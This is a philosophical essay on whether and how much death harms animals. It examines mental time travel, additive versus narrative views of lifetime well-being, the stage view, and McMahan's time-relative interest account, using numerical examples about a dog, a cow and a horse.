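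There is also some evidence about whether animals understand death, which matters for Cigman's condition and for Belshaw's. In 2008, keepers at a safari park watched three chimpanzees stay with a dying companion, Pansy, and caress her. Around the time she died, they inspected her mouth and moved her arms as if checking for signs of life. For days afterwards they refused to enter the room where she had died. A teacher asked Koko, a gorilla who learned to communicate in American Sign Language, when gorillas die, and she signed "trouble" and "old".

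These are anecdotes, and someone had to interpret Koko's signs. They also concern apes, whereas the dispute about farming is mostly about animals like cows and pigs. Fuller also cites evidence that dogs tend to start with the face when they feed on a dead owner, but usually start with the abdomen when they scavenge in the wild. Fuller thinks this suggests some understanding of death, though it may only reflect how dogs behave toward a familiar person. Fuller acknowledges that none of the evidence is conclusive, but uses it to argue that people shouldn't assume animals have no idea of death.

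### How much the evidence can settle

*Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* concludes that the evidence is too uncertain to confirm or rule out mental time travel in any nonhuman animal. Philosophers therefore can't say with confidence whether a cow can imagine its future.

Singer and Nussbaum acknowledge some of this uncertainty and recommend giving animals the benefit of the doubt. According to the abstract, which cites work by Boyle and Brown, among others, this is less helpful than it seems, because if many species are capable of mental time travel, the ability probably differs from one species to another. A jay, for example, might remember where it hid a worm without being able to form any wish about next spring. The more species we credit with mental time travel, the less sure we can be that it gives each of them the desires and projects that were supposed to make death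 harmful.

The abstract also argues that philosophers set the standard for animals too high by exaggerating how much people rely on mental time travel. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation". A woman walking to a bus stop can want to catch the bus without picturing herself on it. Perhaps Bradley's cow can also want something in the future without imagining it. The abstract calls the evidence for such desires and projects in animals sparse but suggestive, and concludes only that we should take seriously the possibility that an early death harms many animals.

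This criticism is persuasive for short-term desires, like the cow's desire for the grass. It is less clear that anyone could plan a career or save for retirement without ever imagining the future. People probably have more desires about the distant future than cows do. Bradley agrees that, if well-being depends on desires, a cow's death may typically be less bad than a person's. But he thinks it may still be very bad for the cow, because it also prevents the cow from forming and satisfying new desires.

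## Whether an animal's good and bad moments add up to a life

When Bradley says that death is bad for a cow because it prevents later satisfactions, he assumes that those satisfactions would have made the cow's life as a whole better. The calculation for the dog with the broken leg depends on the same assumption, since it adds a month worth −120 and five years worth +1,825 into a single total for the dog's life.

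The simplest defense of the idea that an animal's moments add up to a life is the additive view, which holds that lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being. On a graph of well-being against age, lifetime well-being would be the area under the curve. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, names Feldman and Bradley as the view's leading defenders. David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the additive view is wrong about people and that cows have no lifetime well-being.

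### Lives with equal sums

Velleman asks readers to imagine two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and gets better until it ends in a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and gets worse until it ends in a miserable old age. Even if the two lives contain equal amounts of momentary well-being, most people would probably think the improving life is better.

The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a numerical example of a similar pair of lives, which Dale Dorsey (2015) reports in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*. Each life has five twenty-year periods. In one, well-being rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and then 90. In the other, it falls from 90 to 10 by the same steps. Both lives add up to 250. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, it would total 252 and, on the additive view, be the better life.

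Velleman adds that if well-being were additive, every bad year would permanently lower the best total a person could reach. But nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and thinks the subject is already "fifteen years in the hole".

Velleman doubts that good things count for more simply because they come later in life. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, and suspects that the politician wouldn't care which. But the politician would care if the later success came after a long climb and the earlier success came before a collapse. Velleman concludes that timing matters only because it affects how the events in a life are related.

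Velleman's best-known example compares two lives that each include ten troubled years of marriage. In one, you get divorced and immediately find happiness with someone else. In the other, you and your first spouse work through the trouble and become just as happy. At each moment, you are equally well off in both lives. But you regard the ten years as a dead loss in the first life and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. Velleman thinks the second life is better.

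Someone might object that the life in which your first marriage succeeds is better only because you wanted it to succeed. Velleman replies by supposing that, throughout the ten bad years, you had an equally strong wish to start again with someone else but never acted on it. Each life then satisfies one of your old desires and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the life in which your efforts pay off.

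### Suffering that later events redeem

If Velleman is right, the effect of temporary suffering on a person's life depends partly on what comes of it. He points out that people think it is important to learn from a misfortune. On the additive view, someone who has suffered a misfortune could reasonably learn from a book instead, since an equally valuable lesson would make up for just as much of the loss. Velleman thinks the book's lesson could only offset the misfortune, while learning from the misfortune could redeem it by giving it a useful place in the person's life.

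Suppose two dancers each break a leg and spend a month in a cast, and each dancer's welfare for the month totals −120. One discovers during that month that she loves choreography and makes a career of it. The other learns nothing and later gets an equally enjoyable career through a friend. Their welfare adds up to the same total, but on Velleman's view the month does less damage to the first dancer's life.

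This doesn't mean her month was less painful or less bad for her at the time. Velleman thinks later events can't change how well off someone was earlier, so a doctor couldn't justify withholding painkillers because the patient might one day be glad of the experience.

An early death can also mean that a person suffered for nothing. A patient who dies a week after finishing a long and painful treatment loses the years she hoped to gain from it. Velleman compares deciding when to die with deciding how to end a story. A person may reasonably be willing to die with a few good weeks left, or unwilling to die even with only hardship ahead.

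It is hard to see how a dog's suffering could be redeemed in this way. The month in the cast leads to the dog's recovery, but the dog doesn't struggle through it for the sake of later walks or look back on it as worthwhile. If the five good years make up for the month, they presumably do so only by outweighing it.

### Defending the sum

Defenders of the additive view have tried to explain why improving lives seem better. In *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, Hersch and Weltman compare F. Scott Fitzgerald's character Benjamin Button, who is born old and grows younger, with a Button who ages normally. Both get 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Both lives total 52 units, but well-being rises over time for the Button who ages normally and falls for the other.

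At any point in his life, the Button who ages normally has better things ahead and worse things behind. People like to be in that position, just as Parfit's hospital patient hoped his operation was over. Hersch and Weltman argue that this preference concerns what lies ahead rather than the slope of the whole life. The other Button would be glad if his life began to improve halfway through, even though it would then be shaped like a V.

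This is a reasonable explanation of the preference for uphill lives, but it doesn't help with the two marriages, which have the same shape. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, deal with such cases by counting more things as part of a person's well-being at a moment. They allow a theory to count what she enjoys at the time, how the present looks in light of her past, and what she can expect from the future. If an actor called Val wins an Academy Award in 2005 after toiling in obscurity since 1980, the award can be worth more to Val, then and afterwards, than it would be to an overnight success.

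To apply this to the marriages, suppose the ten bad years are worth −2 each and the next thirty years would be worth +5 each in a new marriage, for a total of 130. In the repaired marriage, each good year might be worth +6 because the couple worked for it, for a total of 160. The bad years still come to −20 in both lives. The additive view can then agree that the life with the repaired marriage is better, but only by denying that the two people are equally well off at every moment.

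Others let later events affect the value of earlier ones. Antti Kauppinen thinks an athlete's painful training adds to her well-being if it helps her win a championship and lowers it if she loses. Hersch and Weltman object that this makes the value of her effort depend on luck. They would count the training as good for her to the extent that she could expect it to help her win, and count the victory as good for her only from the time she wins.

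Their proposal shows that one can add up the value of moments and still care about a person's history. But it is so flexible that it is hard to test. They count Val's having once toiled in obscurity as a fact about the present, and when an example seems to refute the additive view, they often suggest changing the numbers until it doesn't. Dorsey says more openly that a moment's value can depend on its relations to earlier and later events, and he thinks this too is compatible with adding up moments. Brown replies in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that combining the two ideas requires stronger and more doubtful commitments than Dorsey recognizes.

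Some philosophers think that improvement is good in itself, whatever the story behind it. This could apply to animals, since a dog's well-being can rise and fall even if the dog doesn't think of its life as a story. The month in the cast would then do less harm before the five good years than after them. Dorsey casts doubt on this view by comparing two weekends. On the first, he has a great time watching football on Friday, is ill on Saturday and feels only slightly better on Sunday. On the second, he is ill on Friday, feels slightly better on Saturday and has a great time on Sunday. He thinks the second weekend is hardly any better, and the timing of a dog's bad month seems to matter just as little.

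Fletcher argues in *All's Well That Ends Well?* that well-being at the very end of a life counts for more than well-being at any other point. If that is true of animals, an hour of terror at the slaughterhouse would make a cow's life worse than an equally terrifying hour in its youth would. That would be another reason to make slaughter painless, but it wouldn't mean that a painless death does the cow no harm.

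### Velleman's argument about the cow

Velleman denies that a cow's life can be better or worse as a whole. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A cow can't conceive of itself as an individual that lasts over time.
2. So a cow can't care about having one sequence of good and bad moments instead of another.
3. Nothing can be good or bad in itself for a being that is incapable of caring about it.
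4. So no sequence of moments is better or worse in itself for a cow than any other, and its moments have no combined value.
5. So death can't lower the total value of a cow's life, because there is no such total.
6. Death can't make a cow badly off at any particular moment either, because a dead cow no longer exists.
7. So death can't harm a cow.

The third step requires only that a being can care about something under some conditions, which makes the argument harder to refute than the view that death harms only those who want something from the future. Harman's severely depressed woman has no desires about her future, but she is capable of caring about it, so Velleman can say that death would be bad for her.

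Velleman questions whether two good days are better for a cow than one, because values often don't simply add up. Two egg rolls on a plate, for example, are usually worth less than twice as much as one. To say how much better two good days are than one, we would have to decide how their values combine, and nothing in the cow's point of view favors one answer over another. He concludes that any total, even zero, would be arbitrary, so the cow's good and bad moments can't be added at all.

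Velleman thinks this explains why killing a person is morally different from killing an animal. People can care about how their lives go as a whole, so an early death can spoil a person's life but not a cow's. The argument also seems to apply to newborns, who presumably can't think of themselves as lasting over time either. He could answer that newborns will develop this ability, but then he would have to explain why an ability they don't have yet can make their deaths bad now.

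If the argument applies to dogs, it also creates a problem for the vet. Each day in the cast is bad for the dog and each later walk is good for it, but the walks can't make up for the days in the cast. So the dog wouldn't benefit overall from treatment, just as it would lose nothing by dying.

### A life of torture and a happy life

Bradley objects by comparing two possible futures for a cow. In one, someone tortures it constantly until it dies. In the other, it is happy and free. If a cow's moments have no combined value, the second future contains better moments but isn't better for the cow as a whole, which Bradley thinks can't be right.

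Velleman could reply that the happy cow is better off at every moment, so there is always a reason not to torture it. This would explain why torture is wrong without adding up the cow's moments. But it wouldn't help when each option is better at some times and worse at others. Pulling a thorn from a dog's paw hurts for a second, while leaving it in hurts for a week. Most people would say pulling it out is better for the dog, and it is hard to explain why without weighing the second of pain against the week.

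Bradley also denies that every way of combining moments is equally arbitrary. We may not know whether two good days are exactly twice as good as one, but any sensible method would rank the happy life above the life of torture. A life could still have a total value even if we are uncertain exactly what it is.

Bradley explains the appeal of Velleman's third step by distinguishing two ways for something to be valuable in itself. The happiness of a school class has reducible value, because its value comes entirely from the value of each child's happiness. A story of someone overcoming an early misfortune may have irreducible value, which comes from how its parts fit together.

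Bradley suggests that a being may need to be able to care about something for it to have irreducible value for that being, but that reducible value doesn't require this. A class of children can't care about anything, yet it is still good for all the children to be happy. Likewise, a cow's good days can add up even if the cow never thinks about the total. Its life can be good because it contains many good days, though it can't be good in the way a story of redemption is.

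The comparison with a class of children isn't perfect, because the happiness belongs to the children and nobody is better off just because the class is happy. A cow's good days all happen to the same cow, so it should be easier to see how they could add up to something good for it. Velleman allows that a person's life spent entirely semiconscious and inactive, with virtually no story, would be worth just the sum of its moments. If a cow's life also lacks a story, it is odd to say that it is worth nothing.

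The torture objection shows that a cow's moments must combine somehow, but not that they combine by addition. Fletcher mentions that one could average them instead. An average would also rank the happy life above the life of torture, but it could imply that a painless death is harmless or even good.

Suppose the dog with the broken leg is three years old and has had 1,095 days at +1 each. If the vet puts it down, its average is 1. If the vet treats it, its life will total 2,800 points over 2,950 days, an average of about 0.95. Judging by the average therefore favors putting the dog down, although it has five good years ahead of it. The same method would favor putting down almost any happy animal with a slight illness.

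Averages also give the wrong result for miserable lives. If a cow's days had all been worth −10, another year at −9 a day would raise the average, so by this measure more suffering would make its life better. A sum avoids both results.

### If only stages of an animal matter

A more radical way to avoid adding up a cow's moments is to deny that they belong to a single being. Bradley mentions the idea that a cow is a series of momentary individuals, each causing the next, but he doesn't think Velleman holds it. Harman considers a related view as a way to rescue the Surprising Claim. On this view, an animal consists of many brief stages, and the stages have moral status but the animal doesn't.

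The stage view could explain why hurting animals is wrong but killing them painlessly isn't. Hurting a cow makes a stage of the cow suffer, and that stage matters. If the cow dies painlessly, no stage suffers, and the later stages never exist to lose anything. The cow itself may lose many years, but on this view that doesn't matter morally.

Harman argues that something can lack moral status even if it consists entirely of things that have it. She imagines that Bill wants to injure you badly because this will prevent a worse injury to a woman called Gertrude a hundred years from now. Bill points out that you and Gertrude together make up an object called Thingy, and says that he is only hurting Thingy to spare it something worse. This is a terrible excuse, because Thingy has no moral status even though you and Gertrude do. Its overall good therefore can't justify hurting you.

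According to the stage view, a cat is like Thingy. Harman objects that this makes it impossible to justify surgery on the young cat that will otherwise die within days. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the surgery causes three days at −10 and then thirty at −4, for a total of −150, and that the cat then has ten good years, or 3,650 days at +1. If the cat is what matters, the surgery is worth 3,500 points to it. But if what matters is each stage, and a stage lasts a day, then 33 stages suffer and all the benefits go to other stages.

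If the rule against making one person suffer just for other people's enjoyment also protects the cat's stages, the surgery is wrong. Harman adds that the surgery is even harder to justify than hurting one being for the sake of another that already exists, because if the vet did nothing, the later stages would never exist and nobody would miss out. Since the surgery is clearly permissible, she concludes that the stage view is false.

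A defender could say that the stages are longer, since Harman leaves their length open. If the stage that begins with the surgery lasted a year, it would have 33 bad days and then 332 good ones, for a total of +182, so the surgery would be good for it. But then painlessly killing a healthy cat early in a stage would deprive that stage of most of a good year. On this view, killing is excusable only if the stages are very short, but then the stage that undergoes the surgery gets no benefit from it.

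Harman concedes that her objection fails if the rule against hurting one being to benefit others doesn't apply to animals or their stages. In that case, the happiness of an animal's later stages could justify the pain of its earlier ones. But she thinks our reasons not to hurt animals would then be much weaker than most people believe. For example, enough pleasure for diners might then justify the suffering on a factory farm.

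Someone could accept this implication and still take pain very seriously, by requiring very large benefits to justify it. But if a cat's future happiness is important enough to justify surgery, it is natural to think it is also a reason to keep a healthy cat alive. A defender of painless killing could avoid this by giving future happiness only what McMahan calls offsetting weight, but then the vet would have no reason to operate for the cat's sake.

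A more modest change would allow a vet to hurt one stage of a cat's life for the sake of other stages of the same cat, but not for the sake of a different cat. This correctly permits surgery and still rules out hurting one animal to please another. But if only stages matter, it is unclear why it matters that two of them belong to the same cat. The obvious explanation is that the cat matters too, in which case it can lose ten good years by dying.

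## Discounting future life for weak psychological connection

A cat can be a single being that matters and still have only a weak psychological connection to itself ten years from now. By then it may remember nothing of today, and its present desires probably don't extend that far ahead. McMahan thinks this weak connection makes the cat's death less bad. On his time-relative interest account, a death is worse the more good life it takes, and the stronger the psychological connection between the victim at death and the later self who would have enjoyed that life. Harman considers this account last among four possible ways to defend the Surprising Claim, because it implies that killing a cow harms it only slightly.

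Psychological connectedness consists of links between a being's mind at one time and its mind later. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023), gives examples such as an experience and the later memory of it, a desire and its later satisfaction, and a belief or character trait that lasts. An adult who goes to sleep tonight will wake up with nearly all of these links intact, whereas a newborn will have almost none to the adult it becomes.

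On this account, an interest is a stake in something, not a desire for it. A cow can have an interest in next month's grass without ever thinking about next month. The strength of that interest depends on how much sense it makes to care, for the sake of the cow as it is now, about what will happen to it next month. McMahan therefore disagrees with Belshaw, who thinks a being must want its future for the loss of that future to matter.

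### The worst time to die

McMahan starts from the same complaint as Belshaw, that the deprivation account makes the earliest deaths the worst. On this account, if two people would both have lived to 80, the one who dies at 20 loses more than the one who dies at 70, which seems right. But a fertilized egg that would have become an 80-year-old loses even more, so if people begin to exist at conception, the worst time to die is just after conception.

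McMahan finds it very hard to believe that death just after conception is the worst misfortune anyone can suffer. If something destroyed a sperm and an egg just before they fused, most people would think there was no significant loss, and it is difficult to see how the same event a moment later could be so much worse. *Age and Death* (Millum, 2015) quotes McMahan's conservative estimate that two out of three human conceptions end in natural death before birth, yet few people treat this as a medical catastrophe. McMahan observes that even most opponents of abortion are far less upset by an early miscarriage than by the death of a 12-year-old.

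His explanation starts from one of Parfit's thought experiments. A man's body is dying, but his brain is healthy. Surgeons move half of his brain into each of his two identical brothers, whose brains no longer work, and both wake up with his memories and character. They are two different people, so he can't be both of them, and Parfit concludes that he no longer exists. Yet the operation seems much less bad for him than an ordinary death, because most of what he cared about in surviving continues in both brothers.

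If that is right, people have a self-interested reason to care about the future because they will have the right links to their present selves, not because they will be the same individuals. Unlike being the same individual, which is all or nothing, these links come in degrees, so the reason to care about a future pleasure can be strong, weak or close to nothing.

McMahan adds that the psychological links must run through the same working brain, and that the brain's continuing capacity for consciousness gives some reason for concern about the future even without those links. If someone learned that a machine would erase all her memories, beliefs and desires, and that a torturer would then torture what remained of her, it would still make sense for her to be afraid. But he thinks this continuity alone gives her much less reason, if any, to care about benefits in the distant future.

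Another of his cases, the Cure, appears in *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (2019). A patient can have five more happy years as she is, or take a cure that gives her a much longer happy life but immediately replaces her memories, personality and values. The account is meant to justify refusing the cure, because the longer life would nominally be hers but would have no psychological connection to her as she is now.

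A newborn, too, has only a weak psychological connection to its future. McMahan wrote in 2002, as quoted by Millum, that the future an infant loses "might just as well have belonged to someone else". On this account, the badness of death rises as a child develops and falls again as the remaining years run out, but for most animals it never rises far.

### The dog's future with a discount

The calculation multiplies each future benefit by the strength of the connection to it. Honma (2025), in *なぜ胎児の死は悪くないのか* ("Why the death of a fetus is not bad"), supposes that someone who dies would have had 100 units of well-being in each of the next two years. If the connection is 0.8 to the first year and 0.5 to the second, the loss is 80 + 50 = 130, instead of 200.

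McMahan gives no formula for how connections fade, but as an illustration, suppose the dog with the broken leg has its welfare t days from now weighted by e^(−t/τ). The weight falls to about 37% after τ days, so a larger τ means the connection fades more slowly. The weighted value of the month in the cast is then −4τ(1 − e^(−30/τ)), and that of the five good years is almost exactly τe^(−30/τ).

| How slowly the connection fades | Month in the cast | Five good years | Total |
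|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | −120 | +1,825 | +1,705 |
| τ = 200 days | −111 | +172 | +61 |
| τ ≈ 134 days | −108 | +108 | 0 |
| τ = 100 days | −104 | +74 | −30 |

The discount barely reduces the weight of the pain, which comes soon, but it removes most of the weight of the happiness, which is spread over years. At τ = 200 days the vet should still set the leg, but at τ = 100 days a painless death is better for the dog. The two options are equally good when e^(−30/τ) = 0.8, which makes τ about 134 days.

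Whether a real dog falls below that line is partly a question of fact. At τ = 134, the dog's connection to itself a year from now would be less than 7%. A dog that still recognizes its name and its owner's voice after a year, and still dislikes the vet, seems to have kept more of its mind than that. But in a passage Millum quotes, McMahan explains that connection also depends on how rich the mental life is and how far earlier and later states of mind refer to each other. A dog may keep most of its habits and still have few thoughts about its past or future.

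The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With this formula, a future at +1 a day is worth at most τ, however long it lasts, so twenty good years would be worth hardly more than five. If the connection never fell below 5%, the dog's five good years would be worth about 147 even at τ = 100, and the vet should set the leg after all. Since the account doesn't specify the curve, it isn't enough by itself to determine what the vet should do.

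### Suffering Now and Suffering Later

McMahan tests the account on two cases. In both, an animal has a condition that will soon kill it painlessly unless someone saves it.

In Suffering Now, saving the animal will cause it moderate suffering for a few days. It will then spend five years feeling neither good nor bad, followed by ten comfortable years with some of the greatest happiness it can feel. In Suffering Later, the animal will have a few days of moderate happiness, then five neutral years, then a few weeks of intense suffering before it dies. Nobody will be able to prevent this suffering later.

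Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first case involves three days of suffering at −4 a day and ten years of happiness at +5 a day. Without a discount, the totals are −12 and +18,250. At τ = 200, which was enough to justify treating the dog, the suffering still counts for about 12 points, but the happiness counts for only about 0.1. The account therefore favors letting the animal die. People who accept Suffering Is Worse may welcome this result, but many others will not.

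In Suffering Later, the discount has the opposite effect. Three days at +4 are worth about 12 points, while three weeks of agony at −50 a day shrink from −1,050 to about −0.1. The account therefore favors saving the animal for the sake of three pleasant days. This is much harder for McMahan to defend, because even someone who believes in Suffering Is Worse has no reason to accept it. Such a person thinks an animal's suffering matters a great deal, but the account makes weeks of agony almost irrelevant. McMahan agrees that Suffering Later is a counterexample to the account as it stands.

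### Tommy the horse

Harman thinks the account goes wrong in a more ordinary case. Tommy is a horse with a serious illness. If he isn't treated, he will live for five years without discomfort, then suffer horribly for several months and die. If a vet operates tomorrow, Tommy will suffer for two weeks, though much less severely, and then live fifteen more healthy years.

The operation seems clearly permissible. But Harman assumes that a horse has a negligible connection to itself five years ahead. If so, Tommy now has an interest in avoiding the two weeks of pain but none in avoiding the later agony or in living the years after it. She contrasts him with Billy, a sick cow whose agony would come soon enough to matter on the account. Harman thinks both operations are permissible for the same basic reason, but the account can justify only Billy's.

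McMahan replies that she has left out Tommy's future interests. Tommy will be alive in five years whether or not the vet operates, and by then he will have a strong interest in avoiding agony. This is an actual future interest, so it counts now. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) quotes McMahan's earlier statement that an act's effects matter for all the interests it affects, "present or future", and asks how to add these interests together. On every day before the agony begins, Tommy will have an interest in avoiding it, and counting all these interests would count the same agony many times.

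The reply doesn't help with Suffering Later, where the animal will have a future interest in avoiding agony only if someone saves it. The reply also depends on the vet's options. In a footnote, McMahan concedes that nothing in Harman's story rules out killing Tommy now. If the vet can do that, Tommy might not be alive in five years, so his later interest is merely possible and the example has the right form to be a counterexample.

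This is a serious concession, because killing a sick horse is nearly always an option. It would be strange if the option of putting Tommy down weakened the case for operating on him.

McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), describes a similar difficulty in a human case. A pregnant woman will have frequent mild pain for the rest of her life unless she has an abortion or takes a pill that would give her child the same kind of pain throughout adulthood. If abortion is unavailable, the child's adult interests will exist whether or not she takes the pill, but if it is available, they may never exist. The child's pain seems to be a reason against taking the pill in both situations, so merely possible interests must sometimes count.

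### Joining the account to the Asymmetry

The simplest repair would be to count all possible interests. The agony in Suffering Later would then have its full weight, and it would be better to let the animal die. But the distant happiness in Suffering Now would have its full weight too, so the account would no longer support Suffering Is Worse. It also could not explain why an embryo's death is a small misfortune, since the embryo has an entire lifetime of possible interests.

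McMahan needs a reason to count possible suffering but not possible happiness. He finds one in the Asymmetry, the common belief that we have a reason not to create a life if it would be bad, but no reason to create a life because it would be good. Benatar also tried to explain this belief.

He connects this belief to death by way of unconnected animals, which lack lasting links to their future selves, like the imaginary being in his argument about moral status:

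1. Whether an unconnected animal continues to exist is relevantly like whether a new animal with the same prospects comes into existence.
2. If a new animal's life would be bad for it, this is a reason not to create the animal, but if its life would be good for it, this is no reason to create it.
3. So if an unconnected animal's future would be bad for it, there is a reason to kill it or let it die, but if its future would be good, this alone is no reason to keep it alive.

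Almost every life contains some suffering, so the conclusion may seem to count against keeping any such animal alive. McMahan avoids this implication by distinguishing reason-giving weight from offsetting weight. A child's expected happiness doesn't oblige a couple to have her, but it offsets her future toothaches, so they may have her if they wish. Because happiness keeps its offsetting weight, McMahan can accept the Asymmetry and still hold that doctors may hurt an unconscious patient to save her life.

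Connected animals have some psychological links to their future selves. McMahan suspects that only much simpler animals lack such links entirely, and that pigs are more connected than cows, and cows more than chickens. A connected animal has a present interest in its future happiness, which is a reason to keep it alive. This reason is usually weaker the further away the happiness is. But the animal's future suffering counts fully, however distant it is.

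Some philosophers prefer a Weak Asymmetry, on which there is a reason to create a good life, but it is weaker than the reason not to create an equally bad one. McMahan works out what both versions of the Asymmetry imply.

| Case | With the Asymmetry | With a Weak Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering Now, unconnected animal | Permissible to save it or to let it die | Permissible to save it, but perhaps no duty to |
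| Suffering Later, unconnected animal | Better to let it die | Better to let it die |
| Suffering Now, connected animal | May be better to let it die. **McMahan concedes that this is implausible** | May be better to let it die, unless two reasons to save it add together |
| Suffering Later, connected animal | Better to let it die | Better to let it die |

The repair gives the right answer in Suffering Later for every kind of animal. It also helps in Tommy's case, because his agony now counts in full whether or not killing him is an option.

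Suffering Now is still a problem for animals with some psychological connection to their future. Such an animal has a fairly strong interest in avoiding pain this week but a very weak one in being happy years from now. McMahan thinks the much greater happiness later may therefore be unable to make up for the pain. He calls this implausible, but not highly so, and lists the corresponding verdict under a Weak Asymmetry as another exception to the generally plausible results.

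The exception looks worse when compared with the first row of the table. For an unconnected animal, every part of the future is equally remote, so there is no basis for discounting later happiness more than earlier pain, and it is permissible to save the animal. A dog with some memory and anticipation may therefore be better off dead in circumstances where it is permissible to save a much simpler creature. It is odd that the dog's slight connection to its future should count against saving it.

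The dispute about unconnected animals also raises the question of how an animal's later happiness can make up for its earlier pain if that happiness is like someone else's. McMahan answers that it doesn't compensate the animal at all. He thinks such animals are just containers for pleasure and suffering, so the pleasure of one can offset the suffering of another. He denies that this is true of persons, and suggests that animals in between may be partly compensated. Anyone who thinks it wrong to hurt one mouse so that another can have a slightly better time will find his view of unconnected animals hard to accept.

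Ordinary lives are less of a problem for discounting than Suffering Now. Suppose again that each of the dog's good days contains 1.5 points of happiness and half a point of suffering. If we discounted happiness four years from now to zero but didn't discount suffering, a day then would seem to count as −0.5. McMahan argues that when happiness and suffering occur close together, we should discount both equally in deciding whether the happiness makes up for the suffering. The dog's good days therefore don't give us a reason to kill it.

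McMahan thinks the version with a Weak Asymmetry is better, but he isn't sure how much it helps. It would support treating the connected animal in Suffering Now if the reason to create good lives could be added to the animal's own interest in living. But then a reason to create happy people should also strengthen the reason to save a person, and McMahan doubts that it does.

McMahan's repair is also in some tension with his objection to Belshaw, whom he criticized for counting a baby's future suffering but not its future happiness. The repair does something similar for beings with no connection to their future. He can point to the widely held belief about creating lives, but someone who rejects that belief has little reason to accept the repair.

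### Objections from Bradley and Broome

Bradley (2008), in *The Worst Time to Die*, rejects the belief that motivates the account. He argues there, and again in his book *Well-Being and Death*, that death is typically worse the earlier it occurs. Luper (2009), reviewing the book, reports that on Bradley's view the death of a fetus might be the worst of all, although abortion may still be permissible.

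McMahan argued that if dying immediately after coming into existence were a terrible harm, it would be extremely important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die that soon. *Early Death vs. Non-Existence* (2013) describes Bradley's reply that preventing great harms isn't always important. Death is bad only because of the life it takes away, and preventing an embryo from existing wouldn't give it any of that life.

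This is a good answer, but it doesn't cover cases in which someone could save the victim. If a doctor can save either a 28-week-old fetus or a teenager, the fetus has more life to lose. McMahan finds it even harder to believe that, other things being equal, the doctor has a stronger reason to save the fetus.

Bradley also seems to think, according to Honma, that a being has a stake in its future simply because that future is its own. The dog on the vet's table is the same dog that will enjoy a walk in four years, and the walk will be just as pleasant when it comes. McMahan acknowledges that being the same individual and having psychological links occur separately only in imaginary cases like Parfit's. He replies that only the links come in degrees, and that without degrees one can't explain why an embryo loses so little by dying.

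Bradley also objects that, to justify refusing the Cure, McMahan seems to have to ignore interests the patient would have only if she took it. In Bradley's example, Mikey has no interest in a food until Jane persuades him to try it and he finds that he likes it. If interests that depend on the choice don't count, trying the food wasn't good for Mikey, which is absurd. *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* replies that Bradley is confusing interests with desires. Mikey always had an interest in pleasure, even though he didn't yet want this food. That seems right, and Mikey is also strongly connected to himself a few minutes later, unlike the patient who takes the Cure.

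Bradley's most troublesome example for the account is the death of a two-year-old. Adults don't remember being two, and two-year-olds have few desires about adulthood, so the account greatly reduces the badness of a death that most people think is terrible for the child. Honma answers that the account reduces the badness of nearly every death. A 40-year-old may have lost many of her present memories and aims by 50, so her death might count as the loss of just under ten years, and a two-year-old's as the loss of just under three. Honma isn't confident in these figures and admits that the account is at some disadvantage here. The account will seem even less plausible to many readers if it counts a 40-year-old's death as a loss of less than ten years.

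Bradley has suggested an alternative for people who are sure that an embryo's death isn't very bad. They could discount the loss more heavily the less the victim has developed the capacity for well-being, such as the ability to feel pleasure and pain. An embryo has hardly any of this capacity, but a two-year-old has plenty, and presumably a dog does too. The dog would therefore lose close to the full 1,825 points by dying after its leg had healed.

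Honma objects that Bradley doesn't explain why this capacity should affect the size of the loss, and Bradley admits that he has no answer. Honma also imagines a patient choosing between two brain operations that lead to equal well-being, one of which destroys many more of her memories. Most people would choose the operation that preserves more memories. Psychological links explain this choice, but the patient's capacity for well-being can't, because it is the same in both cases.

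Broome objects that, on one reading, McMahan's account leads to a circular ranking of lives. Suppose life A has well-being of 1, −1 and 4 over three periods, life B has 1, 1 and 1, and life C ends after the first period with 1. A is better than B because it totals 4 rather than 3, and B is better than C. But on this reading of McMahan's account, C is better than A. If the weight on the last period were 0.2, for instance, the rest of A after the first period would be worth only −1 + (4 × 0.2) = −0.2.

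McMahan replies that only the first two comparisons are about how good a life is. The third is about what is in a being's interest at a particular time, so there is no contradiction. This avoids the circle, but an animal's interest now can then conflict with what would make its life go best. A vet who wants to do what is best for the dog still has to choose between the two.

### Why death usually harms persons more

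DeGrazia thinks that death harms sentient beings who aren't persons whenever their lives would have been worth continuing. He also accepts the common belief that death usually harms persons more. He concludes that McMahan's account explains this difference and that theories of well-being can't. He finds theories that count knowledge or achievement as good in themselves the most promising of these at first glance, but thinks they face substantial challenges.

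Suppose that a dog and an elderly woman each have five good years left, with well-being of +1 a day. The deprivation account gives both a loss of 1,825. With discounting, if τ is 200 days for the dog and 10,000 days for the woman, the dog's loss falls to 200, but hers falls only to about 1,668. Her death is then much worse for her than the dog's death is for the dog, even though her pleasures are no better.

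Most real cases have a simpler explanation. People usually have more years ahead of them than animals do, and McMahan thinks those years are usually better. Fuller finds that death is generally worse for humans with or without a discount for weak connections, although he prefers McMahan's account. DeGrazia's argument therefore matters most when the animal has at least as much good life to lose. For example, a healthy young tortoise might have a century of contentment ahead of it, yet many people would still think the elderly woman loses more by dying. Someone who doesn't share that belief can accept the deprivation account without the discount.

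### Newborns and fetuses

The discount that makes a dog's death less bad also applies to a newborn's. The account implies that a baby who dies at one month suffers a smaller misfortune than a child who dies at ten, although the baby loses more life. Harman thinks this implication counts in the account's favor. Millum thinks the discount should largely disappear by about the age of five, when children typically have lasting memories, form close friendships and understand the past and future.

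Broome suggests that an adult can look back and think that dying as a baby would have been a great loss to him, because he would have missed everything that followed. McMahan answers that nobody can frustrate this backward-looking interest in having survived, because a baby who dies never becomes an adult who has it. He adds that if such interests counted, people could equally appeal to them to argue against contraception.

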